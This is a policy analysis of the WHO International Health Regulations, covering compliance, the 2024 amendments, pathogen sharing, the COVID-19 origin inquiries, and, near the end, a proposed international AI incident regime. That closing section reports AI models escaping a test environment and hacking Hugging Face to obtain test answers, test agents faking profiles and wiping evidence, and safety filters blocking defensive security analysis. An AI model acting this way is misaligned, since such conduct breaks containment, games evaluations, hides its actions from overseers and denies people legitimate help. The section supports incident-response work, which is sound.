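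Malani and Laxminarayan propose that WHO offer to audit countries' surveillance. Countries with a low risk of outbreaks would volunteer, because a good result would persuade trading partners to relax their precautions. Those that refused would then look riskier, which would push the safer ones among them to volunteer too. The idea depends on trading partners believing the audits, and they have some reason to doubt them because preparedness scores have been poor at predicting outcomes.

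Reviewing restrictions earlier would add very little burden. Article 43 gives governments three months to review a restriction, by which time the 30-day bans of Bahrain and the Bahamas, and even Canada's 90-day ban, could have expired. A ban gains most of its time in the first few weeks, so a review after two or three weeks would fit the evidence better. The government would have to show how it had used that time and why monitoring travellers would not now be enough.

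States could also agree in advance how to treat a country that reports Ebola promptly, for instance by admitting its travellers and monitoring them for 21 days. This would answer Worsnop's point about credible commitments only if governments kept to the agreement once their voters were frightened. Under Article 43 as it stands, a government that broke the agreement would face a request from WHO to reconsider.

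## What holds states to the rules

WHO cannot inspect a country without its consent, and the Regulations contain no sanctions, so a government that hides an outbreak or bans travellers without good reason faces no fine and keeps all its rights under them. States face other pressures to comply, but these are milder and most work slowly.

### Reporting, publicity, disputes, law and aid

Under Article 54, states report to the World Health Assembly on how they carry out the Regulations, mostly through yearly scores that officials give their own countries. The scores are a poor guide to whether a country reported its last outbreak on time. The Assembly has also had only a few hours a year to discuss the Regulations.

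WHO can also criticize governments publicly, as Director-General Tedros did over the restrictions on Uganda. But it needs governments' permission to send teams, which gives it a reason to stay polite, as it did with China in early 2020.

Under Article 56, states in a dispute with each other must first try negotiation, mediation or some other peaceful means. If that fails, they may agree to refer the dispute to the Director-General, who can try to settle it but cannot impose a solution. Binding arbitration is available only if both states have accepted it, either for all disputes or for the one at hand. No state accepts arbitration in the declarations that WHO prints with the Regulations, and there is no public record of any state using the Director-General or an arbitrator under this article.

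This is not very surprising, because arbitration can take years and many travel bans last 30 or 90 days. A government that complains about a neighbour's ban may also want to impose one itself, as Uganda did. Article 56 leaves states free to use other bodies, so a country that lost food exports to an unjustified ban could try the World Trade Organization instead.

Domestic law probably does more than any of this to make states comply from day to day. A doctor reports an unusual illness because national law or an employer requires it, and few doctors will read Annex 2 of the Regulations. Latvia told WHO in July 2025 that carrying out the latest amendments would mean changing its epidemiological safety law and two sets of cabinet rules. Once a duty is in national law, a ministry or court can punish an official who ignores it. But national law can also discourage reporting that other countries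 need, as China's secrecy rules did in 2003.

Aid can reward openness, as subsidized meningitis vaccine seems to have done in Africa. But the Regulations do not make aid depend on good conduct, and states promise to help one another only "to the extent possible". Cutting aid to a state that reports badly would often make its reporting worse, since many such states lack laboratories and staff.

### Rules that bind unless a state objects

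Amendments to the Regulations, like the Regulations themselves, bind every state that does not reject them in time. After the Assembly adopts an amendment, the Director-General notifies all states, which have ten months to reject it or attach a reservation. The amendment takes effect two months after that deadline. A reservation stands unless a third of the other states object. Switzerland attached a reservation to the 2024 amendments over a new duty to counter misinformation, citing freedom of expression.

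Amendments to the Regulations can bind states faster than an ordinary treaty can. On 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted amendments that bound 182 states less than 16 months later. The Pandemic Agreement, an ordinary treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025, still bound no states in December 2026.

A government has to reject amendments it supports if its parliament needs more than ten months to approve them. The Assembly made this problem worse in 2022, when it cut the period for rejecting amendments from 18 months to ten. Brazil told WHO that it supported the 2024 amendments and would seek prompt approval in Congress, but it rejected them because its constitution required that approval first. Even the longer deadline was too short for the Netherlands, which had kept it by rejecting the 2022 change. The Netherlands rejected the 2024 amendments because its parliament would not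 finish the approval process by March 2026.

States that don't object to an amendment may still be unprepared to apply it. Eight governments, including those of France, Ireland and South Africa, accepted the 2024 amendments but asked for an extra year to adapt their laws. Others may have let the deadline to object pass without checking whether their laws needed to change.

### What the 2024 amendments added and left out

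The United States started the latest reform in January 2022 with a broad package of proposals. Other states added their own until there were more than 300, and the Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus. On compliance and its costs, the results were modest:

| What some states wanted | What the 2024 amendments contain |
|---|---|
| A body to examine compliance, favoured by the United States and the European Union | A committee of all States Parties that can only advise and assist |
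| A new fund, favoured by developing countries | A mechanism to coordinate existing money and seek more |
| Firmer guarantees of access to medical products | Duties mainly for WHO, with states helping as far as their laws and resources allow |
| Tighter limits on travel and trade restrictions | An option to hold consultations through the Director-General |

The amendments also require each state to have the national authority described earlier, which gives WHO and other states an office to hold responsible for carrying out the rules.

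Consensus gave any determined group of states a chance to block a proposal. Slovakia warned in November 2023 that several proposals, as first submitted, would conflict with its constitution and sovereignty. Poorer countries had reason to distrust a strict compliance body because it would probably have spent much of its time on missing laboratories and staff that they could not afford. Rich countries did not want to be bound to pay for these. The African states' more political model for the committee largely prevailed. The United States had wanted a stronger committee but rejected even this one in July 2025.

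Article 54 bis describes the new committee as "non-adversarial, non-punitive, assistive and transparent". It must meet at least once every two years, and a subcommittee gives it technical advice. WHO called the committee's first meeting for 31 August to 2 September 2026, with draft terms of reference for the committee, the subcommittee and the financial mechanism on the agenda. In *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) objected that the drafts would weaken states' control over how WHO staff carry out the Regulations. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries.

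The draft would let the committee discuss how states manage emergencies, but through "collaboration and peer-learning approaches". Other states could therefore put awkward questions to a government that had hidden an outbreak, but the committee would make no formal finding against it. The Assembly has usually not had time even for such questions.

### Different rules for different states

Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because they had not finished their domestic procedures. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons, mostly a belief that the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty. A state can withdraw its rejection at any time.

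As of November 2025, the states fell into four groups:

| States | Text that bound them |
|---|---|
| 182 states | The Regulations with all amendments up to 2024 |
| Ten of the eleven that rejected the 2024 amendments | The 2005 text with the amendments of 2014 and 2022 |
| The Netherlands | The 2005 text with the 2014 amendment only |
| Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia | The same as the Netherlands, with the 2024 amendments due in September 2026 unless they rejected them by March |

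(Palestine joined in December 2025, which would make 197 parties, although WHO's page still gives 196.)

Every version contains the main duties to assess events, notify WHO and answer its questions, so the differences in the table matter less than they appear to. When people fell ill on the Dutch-flagged *Hondius*, the Netherlands had much the same duty to share information as Britain did. The largest uncertainty is over a pandemic emergency, which the rejecting states could treat as an ordinary international emergency with little change in their duties. It is also unclear whether they can sit on the new committee, which is open to all States Parties but is created by an article that does not bind them.

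### Whether the United States is still bound

The United States left WHO in January 2026, a year after giving notice. It was then a party to the 2005 Regulations as amended in 2014 and 2022, with a reservation on federalism. Leaving WHO probably did not end its status as a party, but the text does not settle the question.

In their account of the American withdrawal, Phelan and Gostin distinguish being a member of WHO from being a party to the Regulations. The Holy See and Liechtenstein are parties without being members. Under Article 64, a party outside WHO can leave the Regulations by sending a notice, which takes effect after six months. In its note of July 2025, the United States rejected only the amendments. Unless it has sent a separate notice of withdrawal from the Regulations, the natural reading is that its earlier obligations continue.

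A lawyer could instead argue that the United States' obligations under the Regulations ended with its WHO membership. The United States became bound through a procedure for members, and Article 64 concerns non-members that chose to join the Regulations, not members that later leave WHO. The July 2025 rejection of the amendments does not settle the question. Even if the United States expected its obligations to end in January, it had a reason to reject the amendments, which would otherwise have applied to it for the four months before then.

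If the United States is still bound, it has to report a dangerous outbreak in Texas within the same deadlines as before. It no longer has a vote in the Assembly that amends the rules, though it could still reject future amendments. If it ignored the rules, WHO could do no more than before. The CDC received a notification about the hantavirus cluster in May 2026, so some practical contact has continued.

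### Pathogen samples in return for vaccines

The Regulations require a state to share information about an outbreak, but they do not clearly require it to share the pathogen. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesia could not afford. Phelan and Gostin list access to samples and genetic sequences, and fair sharing of the benefits from them, among the matters missing from the 2024 amendments.

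The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 is meant to fix this with a bargain:

1. A country that finds a dangerous new pathogen quickly shares samples and the genetic sequence.
2. Manufacturers that take part in the system sign binding contracts with WHO.
3. In a pandemic emergency, they offer WHO a target of 20% of the relevant vaccines, tests and treatments as they make them. At least half of that is a donation, and the rest is at affordable prices.
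4. WHO directs these products to the countries that need them most.

If manufacturers under contract made a billion doses of vaccine in the first months, WHO would have about 200 million (20%) to distribute, at least 100 million of them free. A government that expected a share would have one more reason to be open about an outbreak. The Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* treats the 20% as a minimum and calls for agreements on licences and technology transfer.

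States left the details of pathogen access and benefit-sharing to an annex. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 states ratify it.

### The unfinished annex

Talks on the annex began in July 2025 and were due to finish by May 2026. The March session broke down. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *IGWG6 suspended*, blamed the European Union and other developed countries for refusing a fair system. Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, reports that a European negotiator, Americo Zampetti, later complained of ideological polarisation. On 22 May the Assembly gave negotiators another year.

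*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two designs that have been under consideration since July, a "federated" model proposed by African states and a "hybrid" model proposed by the European Union. Both include binding contracts, a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, and existing sequence databases. They differ over who holds the samples and data, on what terms others may use them, and when a manufacturer starts to owe something in return. Under the African model, materials and data stay with countries or regions. Before using them, a manufacturer must accept an access agreement with the country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

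States also disagree about how much of the contracts to settle in advance. More than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025 and want full terms in the annex. Alternatively, the annex could set minimum requirements and WHO could negotiate with each company later. That would be more flexible, but WHO would have to bargain for vaccines with fewer terms already agreed.

The hardest problem is that a company may not need a sample, because once a laboratory posts a virus's sequence on an open website, anyone can use it to start designing a vaccine without signing a contract. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied in November that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as lawful and traceable access. South Centre's *SC Statement to IGWG 9* (2026) proposes that states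 share materials and sequences mainly through the new system. This would make it harder for companies to avoid their obligations, but strict controls could also slow research. A delay over access terms in January 2020 would have held up laboratories that needed the coronavirus genome to design tests.

The session of 2–13 November 2026 ended without an agreed annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports progress and a renewed promise to have the text ready for the Assembly in May 2027. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the September round brought some convergence but no consensus, even on basic matters such as the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. Adoption in May is therefore possible but far from certain, and ratification would take longer.

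### Whether penalties would help

One view is that weak enforcement keeps nearly every state in the Regulations and talking. Some evidence supports this. Four governments seem to have rejected the 2024 amendments on political grounds even though the new committee cannot punish anyone, and a harsher text would probably have lost more. States also cooperate a good deal without threats. Britain, for example, reported the hantavirus cluster about a day after the first email. But near-universal membership is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules treat a state that does not object as having agreed.

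Others argue that states can treat the duties as optional when they matter most. China probably broke its duty to keep WHO informed in January 2020, and no international body has ruled on whether it did. Governments imposed travel bans against WHO's advice in 2026 and faced little more than criticism. If states follow a rule only when they give up little by doing so, the rule changes little, since many of them would have acted the same way without it.

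Penalties would do nothing for a government that does not know about its outbreak, as in Ituri. For one that does know, their effect depends on timing. In the earlier example, reporting brought $100 million in help and cost $500 million in restrictions, while being caught in silence cost $600 million. Suppose there is also a $200 million penalty:

| Rule | Reporting on time pays if the chance of exposure is above | Reporting after a missed deadline pays if it is above |
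|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67% | 67% |
| Penalty for any state that misses the deadline, if found out | 50% | 75% |
| Penalty only for a state that others expose first | 50% | 50% |

Penalizing all late reports encourages governments to report on time, but it gives those that have already missed the deadline more reason to stay silent, because reporting would mean admitting a breach. Exempting states that report late from the penalty avoids this problem, though it also lets a government wait to see whether the outbreak dies out.

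Imposing either penalty would require establishing what a government knew and when, which would take access to hospitals, laboratories and internal records. States have refused to let WHO have that access without their consent. The first view is therefore more convincing for most outbreaks, where the main obstacles are poor laboratories and honest mistakes. The second is right about a capable government that chooses to hide a dangerous disease, which happens less often but can do far more harm.

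Raising the chance of exposure would make reporting more attractive under all three rules, and it doesn't require the consent of the state that is hiding something. Other countries can test sick travellers and publish what they find, and doctors can write to ProMED. In the example, if these efforts raised the chance of exposure from 60% to 70%, reporting would be the state's better option even without a penalty.

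## Investigating where an outbreak came from

WHO cannot enter a laboratory, seize a market's sales records or question a witness without the consent of the country's government, which may have a lot to lose from the findings. Article 6 requires a state that has notified WHO of an outbreak to pass on what it knows about the source, but no article requires the state to look for the source. Under Article 10, WHO can only offer to help the national authorities investigate.

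The search for the origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, has gone on under these limits for more than six years.

### How China shaped the first inquiry

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to help identify "the zoonotic source of the virus", in the words of WHO's page on the study that followed. Zoonotic means coming from an animal, so this wording presupposed an animal origin, when the main question was whether the virus had one. The request gave WHO no new powers in China.

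That summer a small WHO team agreed a workplan with Chinese experts. China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021), a Chinese account of the study, adds that the team spoke by video with Shi Zhengli, who leads coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The two sides met online four times between October and December. The full international team reached Wuhan on 14 January 2021, more than a year after officials closed and disinfected the Huanan seafood market, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped.

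After quarantine, the foreign experts had 12 days left for field work, according to CIDRAP's *China probe*. They and their Chinese colleagues, 34 people in all, rated four ways the virus could have reached humans. WHO published their joint report in March 2021 (WHO, 2021).

| Pathway | Rating in 2021 | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Through an intermediate animal | Likely to very likely | Farms supplied Wuhan with wild species, but nobody had found an infected one |
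| Directly from a bat or other original host | Possible to likely | Bats carry related viruses, but none close enough |
| On frozen food | Possible | China had found the virus on frozen packaging, but only after the pandemic began |
| Laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely | The institute gave verbal assurances, and the team did no physical inspection |

The case for an intermediate animal was fairly strong. DW's *WHO says lab leak 'unlikely' cause of pandemic* (2021) quotes the team's estimate that several decades of evolution separated the known bat viruses from SARS-CoV-2, which suggested that the virus had passed through another animal. Health Policy Watch's *SARS-CoV-2 origins report finally released* also gives the team's counterargument that animals found with the virus seemed to have caught it from people.

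The ratings for frozen food and a laboratory incident are harder to defend. There was little evidence for either, yet the report rated frozen food, the Chinese government's preferred explanation, much more likely than a laboratory incident, the one it most disliked. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, told Danish television in August 2021 that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention a laboratory incident only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

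Tedros distanced himself from the rating on the day the report came out, saying that the team had not examined the laboratory hypothesis extensively enough and that its members had told him they had trouble getting raw data. CIDRAP's *Report on COVID origins highlights clues to animal-human jump* lists him among those calling on China for more transparency. The United States and 13 other governments expressed "shared concerns" in a joint statement that Good Morning America quotes.

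In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China rejected it within days. A deputy health minister, Zeng Yixin, said the plan disrespected common sense and was arrogant towards science.

### A standing group without the data

Tedros then created a permanent panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), with 27 experts from different countries. Its preliminary report of June 2022 recommended further studies of both animals and laboratories. After 52 meetings, SAGO produced a second report. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) concluded that the available evidence best supports a jump from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. SAGO could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident.

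SAGO had no raw data from any source. It listed what it had asked for and not received:

- more than 500 genetic sequences from people who caught COVID-19 early in the pandemic
- the species, numbers and origins of animals sold at Wuhan's markets, with any test results from the farms that supplied them
- staff health records, biosafety audits and details of research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease control centre
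- the data behind American and German intelligence assessments

Most of this is in China's hands, but the United States also refused WHO's requests. Germany replied that its report was not finished.

The panel divided over the question. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO to leave their names off the 2025 report, and a fourth member, Carlos Morel, resigned two weeks before publication. A Cuban member signed the report but objected to any evaluation of a laboratory incident. The report establishes which records exist and who has withheld them, but it offers little new evidence. Critics quoted by IPS (2025) complained that it added almost nothing to earlier work by independent investigators.

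In February 2026, 23 original members of SAGO restated the findings in *COVID's origins*, a comment in *Nature*. The group's first term had ended the previous October. WHO has called for new members to serve a second term, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, which carries the opening of the comment under the same title.

### The evidence for an animal source

Chinese officials identified 174 people in Wuhan who fell ill with COVID-19 in December 2019. Of those with usable information, 33% had links to the Huanan market, 23% had links to another market and 45% had no link to any market. A later analysis found that an unexpectedly large share of them lived near the Huanan market, even among patients with no known link to it.

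The main objection is that doctors looked hardest for cases near the market. An early case definition included patients with no link to the market or to another patient only if they had failed to improve after three days of antibiotics, a requirement that didn't apply to patients with a link. Suppose 20 of 100 infected people had a market link, and doctors found 90% of those people but 30% of the rest. They would have found 18 linked patients and 24 others, so 43% of known patients would have had a market link, compared with 20% of all infected people.

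This bias does not easily explain why patients without a link also lived nearby, unless doctors found more cases at hospitals in the area, which SAGO told WHO was possible. Even a perfect map of the early cases would show where the virus was spreading in December but might miss an earlier infection elsewhere.

Between January and March 2020, investigators took 923 samples from the market's stalls, drains and equipment, and 73 tested positive for the virus. Some of the positive samples came from stalls that also had genetic traces of raccoon dogs and other wild animals that can catch it. This is the most direct evidence for an animal source, but an infected stallholder could also have left the virus there. None of the 457 animals sampled in and around the market tested positive, but few belonged to the species most likely to carry the virus, and traders had probably removed many animals before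 anyone took samples.

Genetics provides another argument for an animal origin. Early infections belong to two slightly different lineages, A and B, and samples from the market contain both. Researchers who modelled the early epidemic estimated that B entered people around 18 November 2019 and that A did so days or weeks later, in a separate event. Two jumps from animals to people within weeks are plausible if infected animals were on sale, whereas a laboratory origin would require two leaks.

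The same model suggests about eight jumps in all, with a range of 2 to 25, because most new infections die out before they start an epidemic. If one jump in four leads to lasting spread, eight would produce two lineages on average. But the lineages are so similar that one could have evolved from the other in a person whose virus nobody sequenced. The 500 unreleased sequences might show whether this happened, so they are probably the most valuable item on SAGO's list.

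### The evidence for a laboratory accident

Bannan (2026), in *Assessing the Origin of the COVID19 Pandemic Is Still Important*, makes the opposing case. He studied the question as an FBI scientist but writes in a personal capacity. He first notes that the closest known relatives of the virus come from bats in Yunnan, in south-west China, and in South-East Asia, far from Wuhan. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, however, had been collecting bat samples for almost two decades. In an earlier study, its researchers had used Wuhan blood donors as a comparison group because they expected city residents to have little contact with bats.

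But animals also travelled to Wuhan. The joint mission of 2021 learned that farms in Yunnan and other southern provinces supplied the Huanan market. Bannan finds it odd that infected animals would cause no outbreak at markets along the way. This is a fair point, but a small outbreak of what looked like ordinary pneumonia could have died out unnoticed.

The laboratory's work is more suspicious than its location. Its researchers altered bat coronaviruses and did some of this work at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four containment levels. Ralph Baric, an American collaborator, testified to Congress that he had warned that this level was inadequate.

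In 2018 the institute joined EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organization, in a funding proposal called DEFUSE. The proposal included plans to add a furin cleavage site, which helps a virus enter human cells, to SARS-like viruses. SARS-CoV-2 is the only known SARS-related coronavirus with such a site.

The American agency they applied to rejected the proposal, and there is no public evidence that anyone did the work in Wuhan. Furin cleavage sites also occur naturally in other coronaviruses. A greater difficulty is that no known virus at the institute could have been the starting point. The closest one it has described, RaTG13, shares 96.1% of its genome with SARS-CoV-2. The two differ at more than 1,100 of about 30,000 letters, far too many to add by accident or in a few experiments. The institute could have had a closer virus that it never disclosed, but this is a supposition.

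Bannan also argues that the virus was unusually well adapted to humans from the start, because it changed little in the first months. But it also spreads easily among mink and deer, and by October 2023 countries had reported infections in 29 animal species. It therefore looks more like a virus that can infect many hosts than one adapted to people in a laboratory.

Nobody has found an animal that carried SARS-CoV-2 before the pandemic, and Bannan considers this strong evidence against a market origin. With SARS, investigators found infected animals fairly quickly. One large survey for SARS-CoV-2 in Chinese game animals included only 95 raccoon dogs. If 1% of raccoon dogs had carried the virus, the survey would have had a 38% chance of missing it. The researchers also sampled after February 2020 and mostly in natural habitats, whereas the market bought from farms.

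The search for the origin of SARS shows how quickly evidence can disappear. At one market in Guangdong, 14 of 18 animals culled in early 2004 tested positive for the virus. Over the following months, all 1,107 samples from breeding facilities in 12 provinces were negative.

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a 2026 comparison of past escapes, finds that they tend to result from breaches in the laboratory combined with poor maintenance and weak oversight, and rarely from a single technical failure. Evidence of such problems would be in the laboratory audits and staff files that China has withheld.

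China might have refused access even if the virus had jumped from animals, since it has also withheld data about its animal trade. Suppose there was a 90% chance that China would refuse after a laboratory accident and a 70% chance that it would refuse after a jump from animals. If someone initially thought a laboratory accident was 30% likely, the refusal should raise that estimate to only 36%.

On the public evidence, an animal source is more likely. The market findings are specific, while the case for a laboratory origin depends mostly on what the institute could have done. The University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), by several prominent supporters of an animal origin, criticizes "false balance" in media coverage. The complaint is reasonable as far as the published research goes, since that research favors an animal origin.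 But scientists could collect some evidence from the market and almost none from the laboratories, so the research may overstate how much more likely an animal source is.

### Intelligence assessments and China's reply

American intelligence agencies have disagreed since 2021 about where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from. They agree that it was not a biological weapon, and almost all think that nobody engineered it.

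| Date | Animal source more likely | Laboratory incident more likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council (low confidence) | FBI (moderate confidence) | Three agencies |
| 2023 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low) | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025 | No change announced | The CIA joins the FBI and the Department of Energy (low) | One agency |

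"Low confidence" describes the quality of the information behind a judgement, which may be thin or hard to corroborate. An agency can think a laboratory accident somewhat more likely than not and still have low confidence in that judgement. Counting the agencies on each side is also misleading, because they share much of the same information. The FBI and the Department of Energy reached the same conclusion for different reasons.

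In March 2025, German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had in 2020 put the probability that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident at 80–95%. The evidence for this estimate also remains secret, so outside scientists cannot check it.

The American government now treats the origin of COVID-19 as settled. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory accident as the true origin. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, declassified nearly 400 pages. Her office's announcement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, accuses Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, of manipulating intelligence agencies' assessments. Fauci has denied wrongdoing.

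The documents are much less conclusive than the announcement. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* highlights a May 2020 study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a U.S. government lab. The study found that all the conditions for an accidental release were present in Wuhan but did not conclude that one had occurred.

Gabbard cited notes from a 2021 briefing against Fauci. Lawfare examined the notes, which show that Fauci pointed to a paper he thought supported a natural origin but also asked about sick researchers at the institute. A later email shows that analysts treated his suggestions cautiously. South Asian Herald's *Gabbard releases declassified COVID origin files reigniting lab leak debate* reports that the agencies have issued no new consensus.

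China's position has also hardened. In an April 2025 white paper, it declared its part of the search finished and again blamed imported frozen food, an explanation for which SAGO has found no supporting evidence. It wants investigators to look at foreign laboratories that have done coronavirus research. SAGO supports following up any evidence about these laboratories, but it does not accept that the work in China is finished.

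### What accusations cost

Australia's government was among the first to call publicly for an independent inquiry, in April 2020. A week later China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. On 12 May China suspended beef imports from four large Australian abattoirs, and on 18 May, the day before the Assembly adopted its resolution, it announced duties of about 80% on Australian barley. Restrictions on wine, coal and other goods followed over the following months.

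China said the barley duties were a response to unfair pricing, which it had been investigating since 2018. But in November 2020 its embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, which included the call for an inquiry. The call therefore probably made the trade measures worse, even if it did not cause all of them. China removed the barley duties in 2023 and the wine duties in 2024.

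Other governments could see from this that they may lose exports if they ask about an outbreak's origin. China could also see that the answers might be used against it in court. Missouri sued China in April 2020. American courts dismissed most of the case because foreign states generally have immunity, but allowed a claim that China had hoarded protective equipment. In March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion after China declined to take part. The award did not depend on how the pandemic began, and Missouri will have trouble collecting it.

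Data became harder to get as the dispute went on. In early 2023 Chinese scientists posted genetic data from the market swabs to an international database. Foreign researchers downloaded the files, found the animal traces and contacted the Chinese team. The files then disappeared from public view. Tedros said China should have shared the data three years earlier.

Fear of blame from abroad cannot explain all of China's secrecy. The reported order against publishing genomes dates from the first days of January 2020, before any foreign government had accused China of anything. Local officials were already afraid of their own superiors, and a promise by other states not to assign blame would have done little to reassure them.

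### When prevention needs to know the cause

Governments can start responding to an outbreak without knowing where it came from, but preventing the next one may depend on finding out. If the virus came from a market, governments should control the trade in live wild animals. If it came from a laboratory, they should tighten the rules for research.

Governments can do a good deal without knowing how the pandemic started. Suppose better containment for work on bat viruses would cost $1 billion and would avoid $100 billion in expected losses if such work started the pandemic. The containment is then worth paying for if the chance of a laboratory origin is above 1%, and hardly anyone disputes that it is. The same reasoning supports testing animals on wildlife farms. SAGO recommends more surveillance of animals and careful risk assessment for laboratory work on bat coronaviruses.

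Knowing the cause matters more for drastic measures, such as ending a whole line of research or closing farms that employ thousands of people. The United States has already acted on one view of the cause, although the question is unresolved. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new policy on dangerous biological research to replace one due to begin that year. Fifteen months later, according to Bannan, the White House had not produced the replacement, which left a gap in the rules.

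### How aviation separates causes from blame

Governments agreed long ago to investigate air accidents without assigning blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the only purpose is to prevent further accidents. The state where the crash happened leads the investigation. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and see the relevant evidence. The lead state should publish a final report within a year if it can.

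Courts can still award damages or convict someone, but in separate proceedings. Cockpit recordings and witness statements have special protection, so a pilot can usually admit a mistake to investigators without giving a prosecutor the evidence for a case.

States have several reasons to accept this. Accidents happen every year, and a government that hosts one inquiry will want access to another when its own citizens die abroad. A hidden fault in one aircraft may bring down others of the same type. The blame usually falls on an airline, a manufacturer or a crew. Airlines also carry insurance, and treaties set out what they owe passengers' families, so whether anyone can afford to pay rarely depends on the inquiry.

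A pandemic is different in nearly all these respects. Serious ones are rare, so a government does not expect to need the same favour from others soon. The suspect may be a state laboratory or a trade that officials failed to police. SAGO's report for WHO cites economic losses from COVID-19 of at least $11–16 trillion, which no insurer could cover. Evidence also survives better after a crash, because flight recorders are built to withstand one, while a disinfected market may hold little of use. (An AI incident could leave similar records if the developer kept logs.)

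Aviation's system works less well when the state is a suspect. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, denied it for three days, and did not have the flight recorders read until July. In March 2022 a China Eastern jet crashed in southern China, and there was suspicion that someone in the cockpit had crashed it deliberately. Three years later China had still not published a final report. A no-blame rule for outbreaks would therefore probably help more with honest mistakes by farms or hospitals than with an accident at a prestigious state laboratory.

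WHO could still settle the procedure in advance, as aviation does. In 2024 it published a framework, drafted by SAGO, for investigating any new pathogen. The framework covers early patients, wider human studies, animals, the environment, genetics and laboratory safety. If investigators checked nearby laboratories after every such outbreak, a request for their records would sound less like an accusation. States would also have to agree that a team could arrive within days and copy records before anyone had a theory to defend. They have not agreed to this, and governments can ignore the framework because it is only guidance.

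## What a similar regime for AI would require

Several laws require companies to report AI incidents, but no system for AI matches the Regulations. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) write that mandatory international rules specific to AI remain undeveloped. To build such a system, governments would have to decide who watches for incidents, which events must be reported and to whom, who can declare an emergency, and what happens next.

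### Who would notice an incident

A doctor can report an outbreak without anyone's permission or records, but with AI the developer usually holds the best evidence, such as logs of what a model did. Gomez and colleagues find that the early signs of most kinds of incident are visible almost only to developers, who have the least reason to report them.

Outsiders caught some incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to find the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Its security team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, The Record reports. The UK AI Security Institute,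 a government body that tests models, found that agents in its tests had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence, according to Fortune (2026).

An international office could collect reports from victims and testers, much as WHO uses unofficial reports of disease. The existing data are weak. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on English-language news and rarely record which version of a model was involved, so analysts often cannot tell whether incidents have the same cause. Some propaganda campaigns also leave no trace in a developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors, not AI companies, uncovered a network of more than 280 websites that fed Russian propaganda into AI training data.

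### Which events would raise the alarm

Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria for escalating an incident internationally and kept eight. They left out intent, partly because the Regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. An assessor works through the criteria in order, then escalates the incident, alerts other countries, or discards it.

| Criterion | Question | What follows |
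|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Discard if the assessor is fairly sure it was not |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue, since the framework excludes no field |
| 3 | Has an immediate trigger occurred? | Escalate without waiting for harm |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5 | Has harm of a recognized kind reached level 4 on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
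| 6 | Does its spread across borders call for international action? | Escalate or alert |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate |
| 8 | Was it a serious near miss that could happen elsewhere? | Alert if so, otherwise discard |

The third criterion has three triggers, which work like smallpox in Annex 2:

- A model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
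- Someone has taken the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system.

Read literally, the last trigger would apply to every model whose weights the public can download, because the developer cannot shut down other people's copies. The trigger needs a capability threshold like the one for stolen weights.

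Minor incidents can together meet the fourth criterion if they are related. They count as related if they occur within about 30 days and share a technical component, such as a model or dataset. The window is 60 days for incidents involving similar uses or users, and 90 days for incidents involving the same behaviour in different models. A single company can reliably check only for shared components, so the other two comparisons need a central office that receives reports from many companies.

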